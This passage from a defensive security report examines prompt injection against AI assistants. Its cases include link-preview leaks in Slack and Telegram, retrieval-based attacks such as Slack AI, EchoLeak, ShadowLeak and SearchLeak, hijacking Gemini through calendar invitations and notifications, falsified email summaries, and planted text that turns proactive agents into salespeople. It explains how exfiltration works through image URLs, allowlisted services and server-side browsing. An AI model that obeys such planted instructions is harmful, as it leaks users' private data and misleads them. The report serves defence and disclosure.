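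Such a test is good at finding combinations that deserve a closer look, but it cannot show how common the problem is. Participants chose what to test, so popular products were bound to appear more often, and the test relied on participants to identify the agent correctly. A recorded request also shows only that a link preview could send data out. It does not show whether hostile text could cause that particular agent to leak data this way, which may depend on the model.

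### Which defaults have changed

By late 2026, only one of the relevant defaults had clearly moved towards safety.

| Product | Setting that turns previews off | Earlier default | Default in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack apps | `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, both `false` | Previews on | Previews on |
| Anthropic's Slack connector | The same two fields, added to the code by hand | Previews on | No fix from Anthropic |
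| OpenClaw on Telegram | `linkPreview: false` | Previews on | Previews on |
| OpenClaw on Slack | `unfurlLinks` and `unfurlMedia`, both `false` | Previews on, with no OpenClaw setting before May 2026 | Off for links to text pages; no stated default for media |

Slack still previews links in messages from both users and apps unless the sender opts out. But its developer guide now has a short passage on prompt injection, where Slack suggests that developers "consider disabling link unfurls" for messages from a language model.

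The guide is inconsistent about the default. According to the main text, Slack previews all links in messages sent through webhooks, but in one example, a link to a text page in a webhook message gets no preview unless the developer asks for one. Slack fetched Rehberger's ordinary link even though he had used no special settings, and it may fetch a page without showing a preview. A developer who read only that example might therefore wrongly conclude that links to text pages are safe.

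For the same reason, a developer should set both fields to `false`, as Slack instructs for preventing the fetch. `unfurl_links` affects only pages of text, and `unfurl_media` affects only images, video and audio. If only one is off, Slack may still have to fetch the link to determine which field applies.

In May 2026 OpenClaw added the settings `unfurlLinks` and `unfurlMedia` for its replies on Slack, which an owner can also set separately for each account. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Slack*, `unfurlLinks` is now `false` by default, but the page gives no default for `unfurlMedia`. An owner who relies on the defaults may see no preview cards for web pages and still not have stopped the requests, so setting both explicitly is safer.

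OpenClaw has kept link previews on for Telegram. Its *Telegram rich messages and approvals* also describes `linkPreview: false` more narrowly than PromptArmor did. For rich messages, an optional format that supports tables and other layouts, the setting turns off automatic detection of items such as web addresses in the text. This may well prevent previews, but an owner who has enabled rich messages should check that it does.

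A developer or owner can check any of these products by having the agent post a harmless link to a server they control and then looking in the server's log. If the app has requested the address, previews are still on, even if none appears in the chat window.

Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* describes a setting that lets users hide previews for themselves. Other people in the channel can still see the card, so Slack still has to fetch the page to make it. Removing the card from a message is also too late, because Slack has already sent the request.

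The right settings only stop data from leaking through link previews. A misled agent can still write the link, and a person can still click on it. Requiring a click helps, since many people will ignore an odd link, but it doesn't restrict the agent's other tools or remove the text that misled it.

### Who should switch previews off

The chat app's maker controls the preview and the agent's developer controls the message, so either could prevent the leak. Each has some reason to leave the job to the other.

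Slack leaves the decision about previews mostly to developers. It provides the two fields and now recommends them, but previews stay on unless a developer turns them off. Rehberger also argues that any connector through which an AI system posts to a chat app should have previews off by default, perhaps with an allowlist for domains that the organisation trusts. OpenClaw has partly accepted this on Slack, but not on Telegram.

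A good practical argument for this position is that the developer knows which messages a language model wrote, while the chat app often lacks that information. A Slack app may post an agent's answer or a fixed notice from an ordinary program, and a link preview in the notice may be harmless and useful. OpenClaw can even post in Slack as a real person, so a rule that covered only messages from apps would miss those posts.

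Anthropic's connector shows the weakness of relying on developers, because its developer has stopped work on it and thousands of people may still have copies with previews on. Slack could protect all of them by changing its default, without waiting for each organisation to edit its copy. Slack can also tell apps and people apart, at least when an app posts under its own name. Its preview system already does this in one case, since it doesn't notify an app that supplies custom cards about links in the app's own messages. Turning previews off for apps unless they opt in would remove the cards from some harmless apps' messages, but their developers could restore them with one setting.

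PromptArmor recommends that chat apps give developers control over link previews, and that agent developers use that control or pass the choice on to their users. It also proposes that apps let people configure previews for a particular chat or channel, so they could set up channels that are safe for language models.

A setting to turn off link previews for a whole channel would cover cases that the existing controls miss. Slack's two fields apply to one message at a time, so a developer can forget them in one function, and OpenClaw's settings protect only OpenClaw. A channel-wide setting would protect every agent in the channel, including an unmaintained connector or an agent posting as a person. It would also remove the preview cards on other people's messages, which are one route by which strangers' text reaches an agent. Human readers would lose their previews too, which may be acceptable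 in a channel devoted to working with an agent but annoying in a general discussion.

The proposal would still depend on someone choosing the right channels and keeping the agent from posting elsewhere. It would also require work from the app makers, whereas agent developers can use the existing settings now. A developer whose agent posts to Slack therefore has little reason to wait for the dispute to end. If an app has no such setting, the developer can remove links to unapproved domains from the agent's messages before the app receives them.

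## Retrieval that brings strangers' messages into an answer

Switching off previews blocks one route for leaking private data, but the attack starts earlier, when hostile text reaches the model. In Rehberger's demonstrations, users gave the agent the hostile file themselves. When an assistant searches its user's mail or workplace chat, software chooses what the model reads, so hostile text can reach the model without the user supplying it.

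### How retrieval works

A language model does not learn about last week's meeting or a customer's latest email in training, so a workplace assistant looks such things up before it answers. Developers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

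Before anyone asks a question, a typical system splits long messages and files into passages, converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the vectors in an index. Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot* describes searches through billions of vectors. According to an older version of that page, Microsoft builds an index for every Copilot customer without any work by the customer's administrators.

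When the user asks a question, the software converts the question into a vector too, and looks for passages whose vectors point in a similar direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and the bars stand for a vector's length. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for travel and one for software. A question at (3, 1) would have a similarity of 1 to a passage at (6, 2), which covers the two subjects in the same proportion, but only 0.6 to a passage at (1, 3). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear labels. The method can match a question about travel expenses to a message about refunds for flights, even if the two share no words.

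The system copies the best matches into the context window beside the question, and the model writes its answer from everything there. Microsoft calls this step "grounding" and promises answers with citations that the user can check.

Similarity scores reflect what passages are about, regardless of who wrote them. A stranger's email about travel expenses can score as high as the finance department's policy, and both then reach the model in the same sequence of text.

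### Who can write to the index

Retrieval systems usually check whether the user is allowed to read a passage before using it. Slack, for instance, limits its AI answers to public channels and to the private channels and direct messages that the user belongs to. This check stops one employee from reading another's private messages through the assistant, but it doesn't limit who can add text for the assistant to find.

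Only employees can use their company's Copilot, but their mailboxes accept email from outside the company. Anyone who has an employee's address can therefore supply text for Copilot's answers.

Slack is less open, since a person normally needs an account in the workspace to post there. But every member can search posts in any public channel, including channels they have never joined. Companies can also share a channel with a supplier or customer. Slack then gives each outside partner its own indexed copy of a message, so a partner's employee can write text that ends up in another company's index.

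These are all cases of system selection, the middle of the three degrees of automation.

### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI lets people ask questions about their workspace in ordinary language. PromptArmor showed how someone with an account in the workspace could use the tool to steal data from a private channel they could not open.

In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to a service) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted an instruction there. When the developer later asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages. The model followed the instruction and showed a fake error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker.

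The attacker did not know the key, but the planted message named the service the key belonged to, which probably helped the search find the message. PromptArmor thought an attacker might not need to name the secret at all, but it inferred this from the other messages the search returned and did not demonstrate it.

The answer cited only the developer's own private channel. The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of search results, so the developer was unlikely to notice it. In a second demonstration, which produced a fake login link but stole no data, Slack AI did cite the attacker's message. Citations that vary in this way are weak evidence of what text a model was given. The retrieval software has an exact list of the passages it supplied, and a designer can show users that list.

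PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, explaining that all members of a workspace can search its public channels and that "This is intended behavior." Slack was right about who could read the attacker's message, but PromptArmor's complaint was about how the message affected an answer that contained private data.

PromptArmor published its report on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a security update on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that the attack worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and required an existing account in the same workspace. Slack also said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

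The need for an account limits the attack, though less so in a large company, where thousands of people may have accounts. This limit may also have weakened on the day of PromptArmor's report, when Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. PromptArmor expected that an outsider could then hide an instruction in a document and wait for an employee to upload it, but it had finished testing before the change.

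Slack's update does not describe the patch. Slack still searches public channels that the user has not joined, so the patch did not separate public text from private text in general. It more likely changed how the assistant handles instructions or links, which would block the demonstrated leak but still let public and private text mix.

### EchoLeak, 2025

The next attack required neither an account nor a click. Aim Labs, then the research group of Aim Security and now part of Cato, found that one email from an outside sender could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data. It named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

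The email had no effect until its recipient asked Copilot a question and the search selected the email. The model then followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information from the context window and put it into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot's web page loaded the image automatically, much as a chat app fetches a link to preview it, and the request carried the information towards the attacker's server.

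A leak depended on the search retrieving the attack email, so Aim Labs wrote it to match questions on many workplace topics. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for various questions. He gives no retrieval rate, which makes it hard to say how often a real user would have triggered the leak.

Anything in the context window could leak, including the earlier conversation, the retrieved passages and the names of the user and the organisation. This was only part of the data Copilot could access. The user's question largely determined which private files were in the context window with the email, so a question about salaries exposed far more than one about the lunch menu.

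Four kinds of defence failed:

- a classifier meant to detect prompt injection in incoming text
- a filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers
- a content security policy, which is a list of the domains from which a web page may load images
- Copilot's source citations, which did not mention the email

The first two controls had to recognise harmful text, which can take endless forms. The content security policy was firmer because the browser enforced it whatever the model wrote. The browser obeyed the policy's list of permitted services, but a Microsoft service on that list would fetch an outside address on request. Anyone writing an allowlist therefore needs to check what each permitted service does with the requests it receives, as well as who owns it. *Silent Egress* did not test its own allowlist against this route.

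Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June, although Ravia's report is dated 31 May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have protected them before the fix.

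Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. CISA also recorded no exploitation in June 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the best evidence would be in Microsoft's logs.

### What the EchoLeak ratings measure

Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the components of both scores. Both rate the attack as easy, needing no privileges and able to expose a great deal of private data. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes two factors that the database's score leaves out: an effect beyond Copilot and a small loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter something.

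CISA judged that an attacker could automate EchoLeak but not an attack using the flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector. EchoLeak arrives by email, which fits this judgment, since an attacker can easily send the same message to thousands of addresses.

The automated forecasts are much less helpful. In November 2026, the EchoLeak record listed a 7.2% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw eighteen months earlier. The forecast for the Slack connector, which Anthropic never fixed, was far lower, so anyone who ranked the two by forecast would address the already fixed flaw first.

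### How new EchoLeak was

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes it more narrowly as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Removing the need for a click was an important step, but the rest of the attack was familiar. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ten months earlier, the Slack AI attack had combined a planted message, a private message and a web address in the same way.

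Aim Labs also proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. These cases are still indirect prompt injection, but Ravia argues that they deserve a separate name because defenders can build better protection against a specific pattern, just as programmers developed a specific safeguard against one type of memory error. The pattern he means is an outside email that refers to information beyond its own contents. Such references may be easier to detect than hostile intent in general, though honest emails contain them too, for example when a client asks for the figures from last month's report.

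A retrieval system can also select content by its source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, proposes answering from internal material by default. An email from an unknown sender would then not be retrieved alongside an internal project file unless the user asked for outside messages.

A ban on outside mail would make retrieval considerably less useful, because much of the mail that people ask about comes from outside. A salesperson asking what a customer wrote needs the customer's message but rarely needs payroll records as well, so a rule against mixing sources would be less disruptive than a ban. Reddy and Gujral also suggest such a rule, with each answer drawn from only one level of trust.

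The paper also includes a table showing which defences would have stopped each stage of EchoLeak. Designers should treat its entries as predictions. One passage describes them as results of "our tests", but according to the paper's list of limitations, the work included no experiments.

### ShadowLeak and the request that the customer cannot see

In EchoLeak, the data left through the user's browser. A few months later, the security company Radware found a leak in which the user's computer did not send the data at all. Radware's *ShadowLeak* concerns Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The agent spends up to half an hour reading sources before it writes a report, and users can connect it to services such as Gmail.

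Radware sent a test mailbox an email with instructions that a human reader might not notice. The mailbox also held a message from a personnel department with an employee's name and address. When the user asked the agent to research the day's emails, it read both messages. It put the employee's details in a URL on the attacker's server and opened the URL with its browsing tool.

The agent refused Radware's direct requests and treated the address as suspicious. When later versions of the email did get a request through, the data was sometimes missing. After several rewrites the email worked every time, although Radware does not state how many times it ran the test. The model's caution made the attack harder but did not firmly limit what the agent could send.

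The example user's request in Radware's test also favoured the attacker. It asked the agent to check every source that could supply information, which gave the agent a reason to open addresses it found in the mail. A narrower request might have made the visit look more out of place. Radware expected the same attack to work through other connected services, such as shared drives and calendars, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

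OpenAI's own servers sent the request, which hid it from the customer. As with Slack's preview requests, the leak never crossed the customer's network. The employee's computer exchanged data only with ChatGPT, which looked like ordinary use. Browser rules about images did not matter because the answer did not have to display anything. The mail provider could have recorded at most that ChatGPT had read the mailbox, which the user had authorised.

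EchoLeak was also partly hidden. Radware classes it as a leak from the user's side, and the browser did send the first request, but that request went to a Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker. A company that inspected its traffic closely might have found the private data in that first request, but with ShadowLeak there was no such request to inspect.

Only the provider could have blocked or recorded the final step. At the time, Radware found no restriction on the addresses the agent could open, although OpenAI did restrict the addresses of images in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has since described an address check for links that its agents open. The customer's main options were to leave the mailbox unconnected or to avoid giving one task access to both private mail and the open web.

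Radware recommends removing invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, but admits this does little against a persuasive message in visible text. It prefers continuous monitoring that compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for. Radware sells protection for agents, so it stands to gain from that advice. A customer can also monitor an agent in someone else's cloud only if the provider shares a record of the agent's actions.

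Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware's findings became public on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

### SearchLeak, a year after EchoLeak

In June 2026 the security company Varonis reported another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its enterprise search page. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that started with one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Part of the address was meant to hold a search query, but Copilot treated the text there as instructions.

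Retrieval therefore had a different role than in EchoLeak. The hostile instruction arrived in the link and Copilot's search supplied only the private data, so keeping strangers' emails out of the index would not have helped.

The data got out in almost the same way. Copilot put it into the address of an image, and the browser loaded the image automatically. Microsoft's filter for model output took effect too late to stop the image from loading. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which then fetched the attacker's address from its own servers.

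The list of permitted image sources that Aim Labs published with EchoLeak already included Bing's domain. Checking that list for services that fetch outside addresses could have revealed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft evidently stopped the attack that Aim Labs reported, but the same weakness remained in another permitted service.

Varonis advises companies to check every permitted domain for this behaviour and to clean a model's output before the browser displays any of it. Assistants display answers while the model is still writing them, so if a filter waits for the complete answer, the browser can act on the unfinished text before the filter runs. A designer could also stop displaying images whose addresses the model has written, which would remove this route and take little away from a tool that mainly answers questions in text.

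The demonstration leaked the title of one email, which can be serious because titles sometimes contain login codes. Varonis also lists meeting details, files and salary information among the data at risk, reasoning that Copilot can search whatever its user can open. This is a reasonable inference, but the published example shows a much smaller leak.

Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft rated it critical, knew of no exploitation and had already fixed it without any action by customers. The advisory does not specify whether Microsoft changed Bing, the list of permitted domains or only the search page, so it does not rule out that a third service could be used in the same way.

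### How much the victim had to do

| Case | Where the hostile instruction was | What the victim had to do | What contacted the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | A message in a public channel | Ask a related question, then click a link in the answer | The victim's browser |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email | Ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email | A Microsoft service |
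| ShadowLeak, 2025 | An email | Start a research task that included the mailbox | OpenAI's servers |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | A link to Microsoft's own site | Click the link | Bing |

The two clicks differ from those companies usually train staff to avoid. The Slack AI link appeared in an answer the victim had asked for, in a tool the employer provided. The SearchLeak link led to a real Microsoft domain, so checking the address, as staff are usually advised to do, would have been reassuring. Varonis suggests looking out for long, encoded queries in such links, but many legitimate links have them too.

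EchoLeak and ShadowLeak needed no click, and reports on both describe them as requiring no user interaction. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, for example, states this about ShadowLeak. But someone had to start the research task, so an email to a person who never used the agent would have had no effect. This matters when estimating how many people an attack can reach, although regular users would have triggered the leak by using the product as intended.

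Official scores are inconsistent about whether these attacks require user interaction. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database both recorded that EchoLeak required none. For SearchLeak, Microsoft recorded that interaction was required and gave a score of 6.5, while the database recorded that none was required and gave 7.5, as the vulnerability listing *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows. Microsoft's version fits the published attack better, since nothing happened until the victim clicked. The database made its assessment on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained how the attack worked.

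## Notifications, calendar invitations and automatic summaries

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both started with an email. A phone's assistant may also read calendar entries, text messages and alerts from dozens of apps, all of which can contain text from other people.

### How a stranger's message reaches an assistant

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's assistant Gemini gets this access. A main model responds to the user and passes tasks to specialised agents, such as those for Gmail, Google Calendar and household devices. If the user asks about today's meetings, the calendar agent looks them up and returns them to the main model, which writes the answer. On Android phones, another agent has a tool for reading notifications, according to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026).

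A user who lets an assistant use these services exposes it to text written by other people. The sender of a meeting invitation writes the event's title, and the sender of a text message writes the words in the alert. Anyone who can contact the user through these services can therefore put text in front of the assistant, which may also be able to read the user's private mail and unlock their windows.

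Google Calendar lets users choose whether to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. They also note Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Even a strict setting does little against a spouse, a colleague or anyone else the user already knows.

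In the documented attacks on phones, the user first asked the assistant to read something. Some software, such as Apple Intelligence, summarises notifications as they arrive, without a request from the user. Nassi and colleagues warned that such features could allow attacks that need no user action, but they did not test this.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini's website, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most tests they sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title, then asked the assistant about upcoming events. They also put instructions in the subject lines of emails. An attacker would have needed the victim's email address and an ordinary computer.

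Google allowed only the main model to start another agent, so that a hostile calendar entry could not directly operate the heating. The researchers got around this limit by delaying the harmful action until later in the conversation. Their 14 scenarios ranged from unwanted advertising to opening a home's windows.

| Scenarios | Risk at the time | Expected risk with better defences |
|---|---|---|
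| Streaming video of the user through Zoom, opening windows, leaking emails, spreading from one mailbox to another | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Reading out abuse, switching on a boiler, switching on lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Advertising, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

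The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but 10 of the 14 scenarios have such a rating, which is 71%. The researchers may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since they carried it out through both an invitation and an email. That would make it 11 of 15, or 73%.

Three scenarios are extensions of other demonstrations. The researchers inferred the phishing risk from their advertising test and the self-spreading attack from their email leak, and they relied on earlier work by Johann Rehberger for disinformation. The two leaks were small, exposing the titles of six meetings in one case and the subject of one email in the other. The tests on household devices and Zoom are the stronger evidence because the assistant carried out the harmful action itself in those tests.

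The ratings come from a method that the researchers adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. It combines the harm an attack could do with a likelihood score, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + time + interaction) / 6

A high score means that the attacker needs little. As the researchers describe it, a typical attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.5. Any average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The formula measures how easily someone could attempt an attack. It does not include how often the assistant follows the attacker's instructions, so "very likely" does not mean that an attempt usually succeeds.

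The ratings expected with better defences are more sensitive to small changes in scoring. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would then need advanced knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the average to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise it to 1.33, and the six most serious scenarios would again be rated high risk. The researchers estimated these scores without testing the defences.

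The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and later said that it had introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for planted instructions. It said it had also rerun the original attacks, with variations, to check the changes. Google's statement calls the attacks theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them working on its public products.

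### Notifications and messages from the wrong person

The security company SafeBreach, where co-author Or Yair works, later tested the new defences, this time with hostile text in notifications. SafeBreach lists SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger as possible sources, and says that any app that can trigger an alert on the phone would work. Calendar settings don't protect against this attack. To block it, a user would have to stop the assistant from reading notifications.

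The simplest attack needed only the tool that read the notifications. The planted text made Gemini announce a message that nobody had sent and attribute it to one of the user's real contacts. In SafeBreach's example, the fake message appeared to come from the user's manager and asked for confidential research documents. The attacker could use the same planted text against many victims because it did not require knowing the contact's name.

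A wary person reading a phishing message on WhatsApp may notice that it came from an unfamiliar number. Someone who hears the message while driving has to rely on the assistant to say who sent it. A designer could make the sender harder to fake by having ordinary software announce the sender's name, which the phone already has, and letting the model handle only the body of the message.

SafeBreach also made Gemini operate household devices and start a Zoom video call. A confirmation step failed to prevent such actions because the user did not understand what they were confirming. SafeBreach used the same weakness to make changes that outlasted the conversation, such as adding a false fact to Gemini's long-term memory and scheduling a daily task that read out the user's recent messages. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so SafeBreach expected an attack on a phone to affect the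 assistant on the user's other devices too.

SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach's account, published in June 2026, mentions no attacks on real users.

This history casts doubt on the reassuring column of the earlier risk table, which assumed that an attacker would need months and a cluster of processors. SafeBreach bypassed Google's changes by trial and error within weeks of their announcement, and describes no special hardware. This isn't a direct test of the estimate, since Google's defences differed from those Nassi and colleagues had in mind.

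### Manipulated email summaries

A summary saves time because the reader can skip the original message, but reading the original is also the best chance to notice warning signs such as a strange sender, clumsy wording or a demand that doesn't fit the rest of the message. The assistant rewrites the message in its own even tone and shows the summary in a Google or Microsoft panel.

Even a summariser that cannot send mail, open links or read other files can tell its user something false, and the user may then do what the attacker wants.

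In July 2025 a researcher demonstrated a prompt injection attack on Gemini's email summaries in Gmail through 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI products. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email containing an instruction that Gmail did not display. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's password was no longer safe, with a phone number to call. The email looked harmless and needed no link or attachment, so spam filters had little to detect.

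Google told reporters that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links would not have helped with the demonstration, which used a phone number. Figueroa suggests checking finished summaries for web addresses, phone numbers and urgent security language. Google said that nobody had used the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. Google now tells users on its help pages that Gemini may warn them about a malicious email, leave it out of the answer or refuse to answer.

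Eight months later, the security company Permiso published a similar finding about Microsoft's Copilot in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, which compares three ways of summarising the same kind of email. Outlook's "Summarize" button rejected an obvious planted instruction but behaved less predictably when the email was longer and more natural. The chat panel in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary followed by the attacker's addition, such as a false security alert with a link.

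Permiso gives no success rates, so the order of the three interfaces is only a rough guide. The inconsistency is still a problem for users because they see one product called Copilot and have no reason to think the same email is riskier in Teams than in Outlook. A company that tests its defences in one interface learns little about the others.

Permiso also saw Copilot search the user's recent Teams messages and put material from them into the attacker's link, much as in the retrieval attacks. The data would reach the attacker only if the user clicked the link, and a false security alert gives them a reason to click.

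Microsoft received the report on 23 January 2026, reproduced the flaw within five days and finished its fix on 11 March. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, which recorded no exploitation and judged that an attacker could not automate the attack.

In the Gmail and Copilot cases, the attacker added a security warning to an otherwise accurate summary, and an alert reader might have wondered why it was there. Gibney, who works for the security company Forcepoint, tested an attack without that clue in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. Gibney built a simple summariser around Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The test email concerned an invoice, and hidden text in it gave a different amount and date from those the reader could see.

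Gibney ran the summariser ten times on a clean email and ten times on the altered one. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false date and an amount more than five times the real one. They also left out the real deadline and the name of a person in the visible text, and none mentioned that the email contained conflicting details. An accounts clerk who relied on the summary would have had no reason to check the email.

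The ten-out-of-ten result is less conclusive than it sounds because Gibney tested one message on one model, set to vary its wording as little as possible. The ten runs were therefore close to one run repeated. The summariser also had no defences. The test shows how complete the deception can be when an attack works, but it does not estimate how often one would work against Gmail or Outlook.

All three cases relied on a difference between the text the mail program displayed and the text the model received. Gibney recommends giving the model only what the reader can see. This would have removed the planted text in his test, and anyone who opened the email could then at least find whatever had misled the assistant. It would not help a person who never opens the email, or someone listening to messages in a car.

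### Agents that make suggestions unasked

A summary answers a request, but proactive agents use what they know about the user to offer suggestions without being asked. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a company could use such an agent to sell its own product. The company could write text attached to that product, but it could not see the user's data, change the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions.

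The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, helped simulated users choose among three options in areas such as shopping, travel and software. A second language model played the user and made the final choice. The researchers repeated the experiment with six models in that role and in three test environments, PARE, TGL and ProPerSim, which differ in how the agent gets information about the user and decides when to speak.

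Each combination was tested on 144 cases with neutral text from the company and on the same 144 with planted instructions telling the agent to favour the company's product, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next steps. The table shows how often the simulated user explicitly chose the product.

| Environment | Neutral text | Planted instructions | Average gain, in percentage points | Range across the six user models |
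|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 | 64.6 to 88.2 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 | 33.3 to 57.6 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 | 28.5 to 36.8 |

The gains arose because the agent recommended the product more often and users accepted a larger share of its recommendations. In ProPerSim, most of the change came from more frequent recommendations, which rose from 36.0% to 73.5% of cases, while the share that users accepted rose only from about 73% to 80%. In PARE, both rose steeply, with the share accepted going from about 22% to 87%.

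Appeals to the user's personal needs seem to explain much of the difference in PARE. With GPT-5 also playing the user, acceptance was 43.8% when the instruction was only to favour the product. Adding an instruction to link the product to the user's needs raised acceptance to 79.9%, while adding only offers of further help lowered it to 34.0%. In ProPerSim, where the agent routinely received personal information, linking the product to the user's needs added only about five points.

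The company did not know those needs. It wrote one general instruction, and the agent filled in the details from the user's notes. No private data had to leave the system, so the kind of rule on outside addresses that stopped the leaks in *Silent Egress* would not have prevented this.

The harm is also harder to define than that of a stolen password. Every product met the user's main requirements, so Wang and colleagues did not test whether an agent could sell someone a plainly unsuitable one. When the product was worse and more expensive than its rivals, users accepted it less often, but some still did. These users get a usable product and may never learn that the advice served the seller.

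A smaller test allowed up to five exchanges about requests such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work. The user fully agreed in six of 25 cases (24%), up from two (8%). The agent's behaviour changed much more, as it supported the outsider's goal at some point in 92% of conversations, up from 32%.

Simulated users cannot show how many real people would accept such advice. A model playing a customer spends no money, has no past experience of bad recommendations and cannot ask a friend or check another website. In the main test, it also had to decide after a single proposal. Real people might be more suspicious, or might accept the advice with less thought than a model that reads every line.

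The results depend heavily on the choice of simulated user. In TGL with neutral text, the agent recommended the product at nearly the same rate to all six simulated users, but Claude Opus 4.6 accepted it in 1.4% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 35.4%. The effect is more credible because all six moved in the same direction. But language models learn from similar text and may be similarly susceptible to a well-argued, personal recommendation, so their agreement is weaker evidence about people than agreement among six separate groups of human volunteers would be. The 77.4 points are mainly evidence that the agent changed sides, which the researchers observed directly, and only a weak forecast of sales.

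### Opening Android to rival assistants

Phones already make suggestions of this kind, and European regulators want more companies to be able to offer them. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a binding decision under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital platforms. The decision requires Google to give other companies' AI services the same access to 11 Android features that its own services have.

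About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device, and the European Commission argues that rivals cannot compete fairly while Gemini alone can use many of the functions that make an assistant useful. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists these functions, which include responding to a spoken wake word, acting inside other apps, reading the screen and offering suggestions unasked. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) states the aim as equal footing for competitors and more choice for users.

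The list does not name notifications, but several features would bring in text from other people. In one of the Commission's examples, an assistant shows a flight number when the user's partner asks for it in a message. To do that, the assistant has to read the incoming message before the user has asked it anything.

Google objected on the day of the decision. It argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that phone makers already vet the assistants that receive powerful permissions, and that the decision would remove this safeguard. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, give the technical case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They warn that indirect prompt injection could have severe results if an agent has deep access to the phone.

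The Commission included some safeguards. Users must consent before an assistant gets access, and Google may require an app to meet security standards for five sensitive features, including screen automation and unprompted suggestions. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, describes this certification scheme as markedly more flexible than the April draft and says it returns some discretion to Google.

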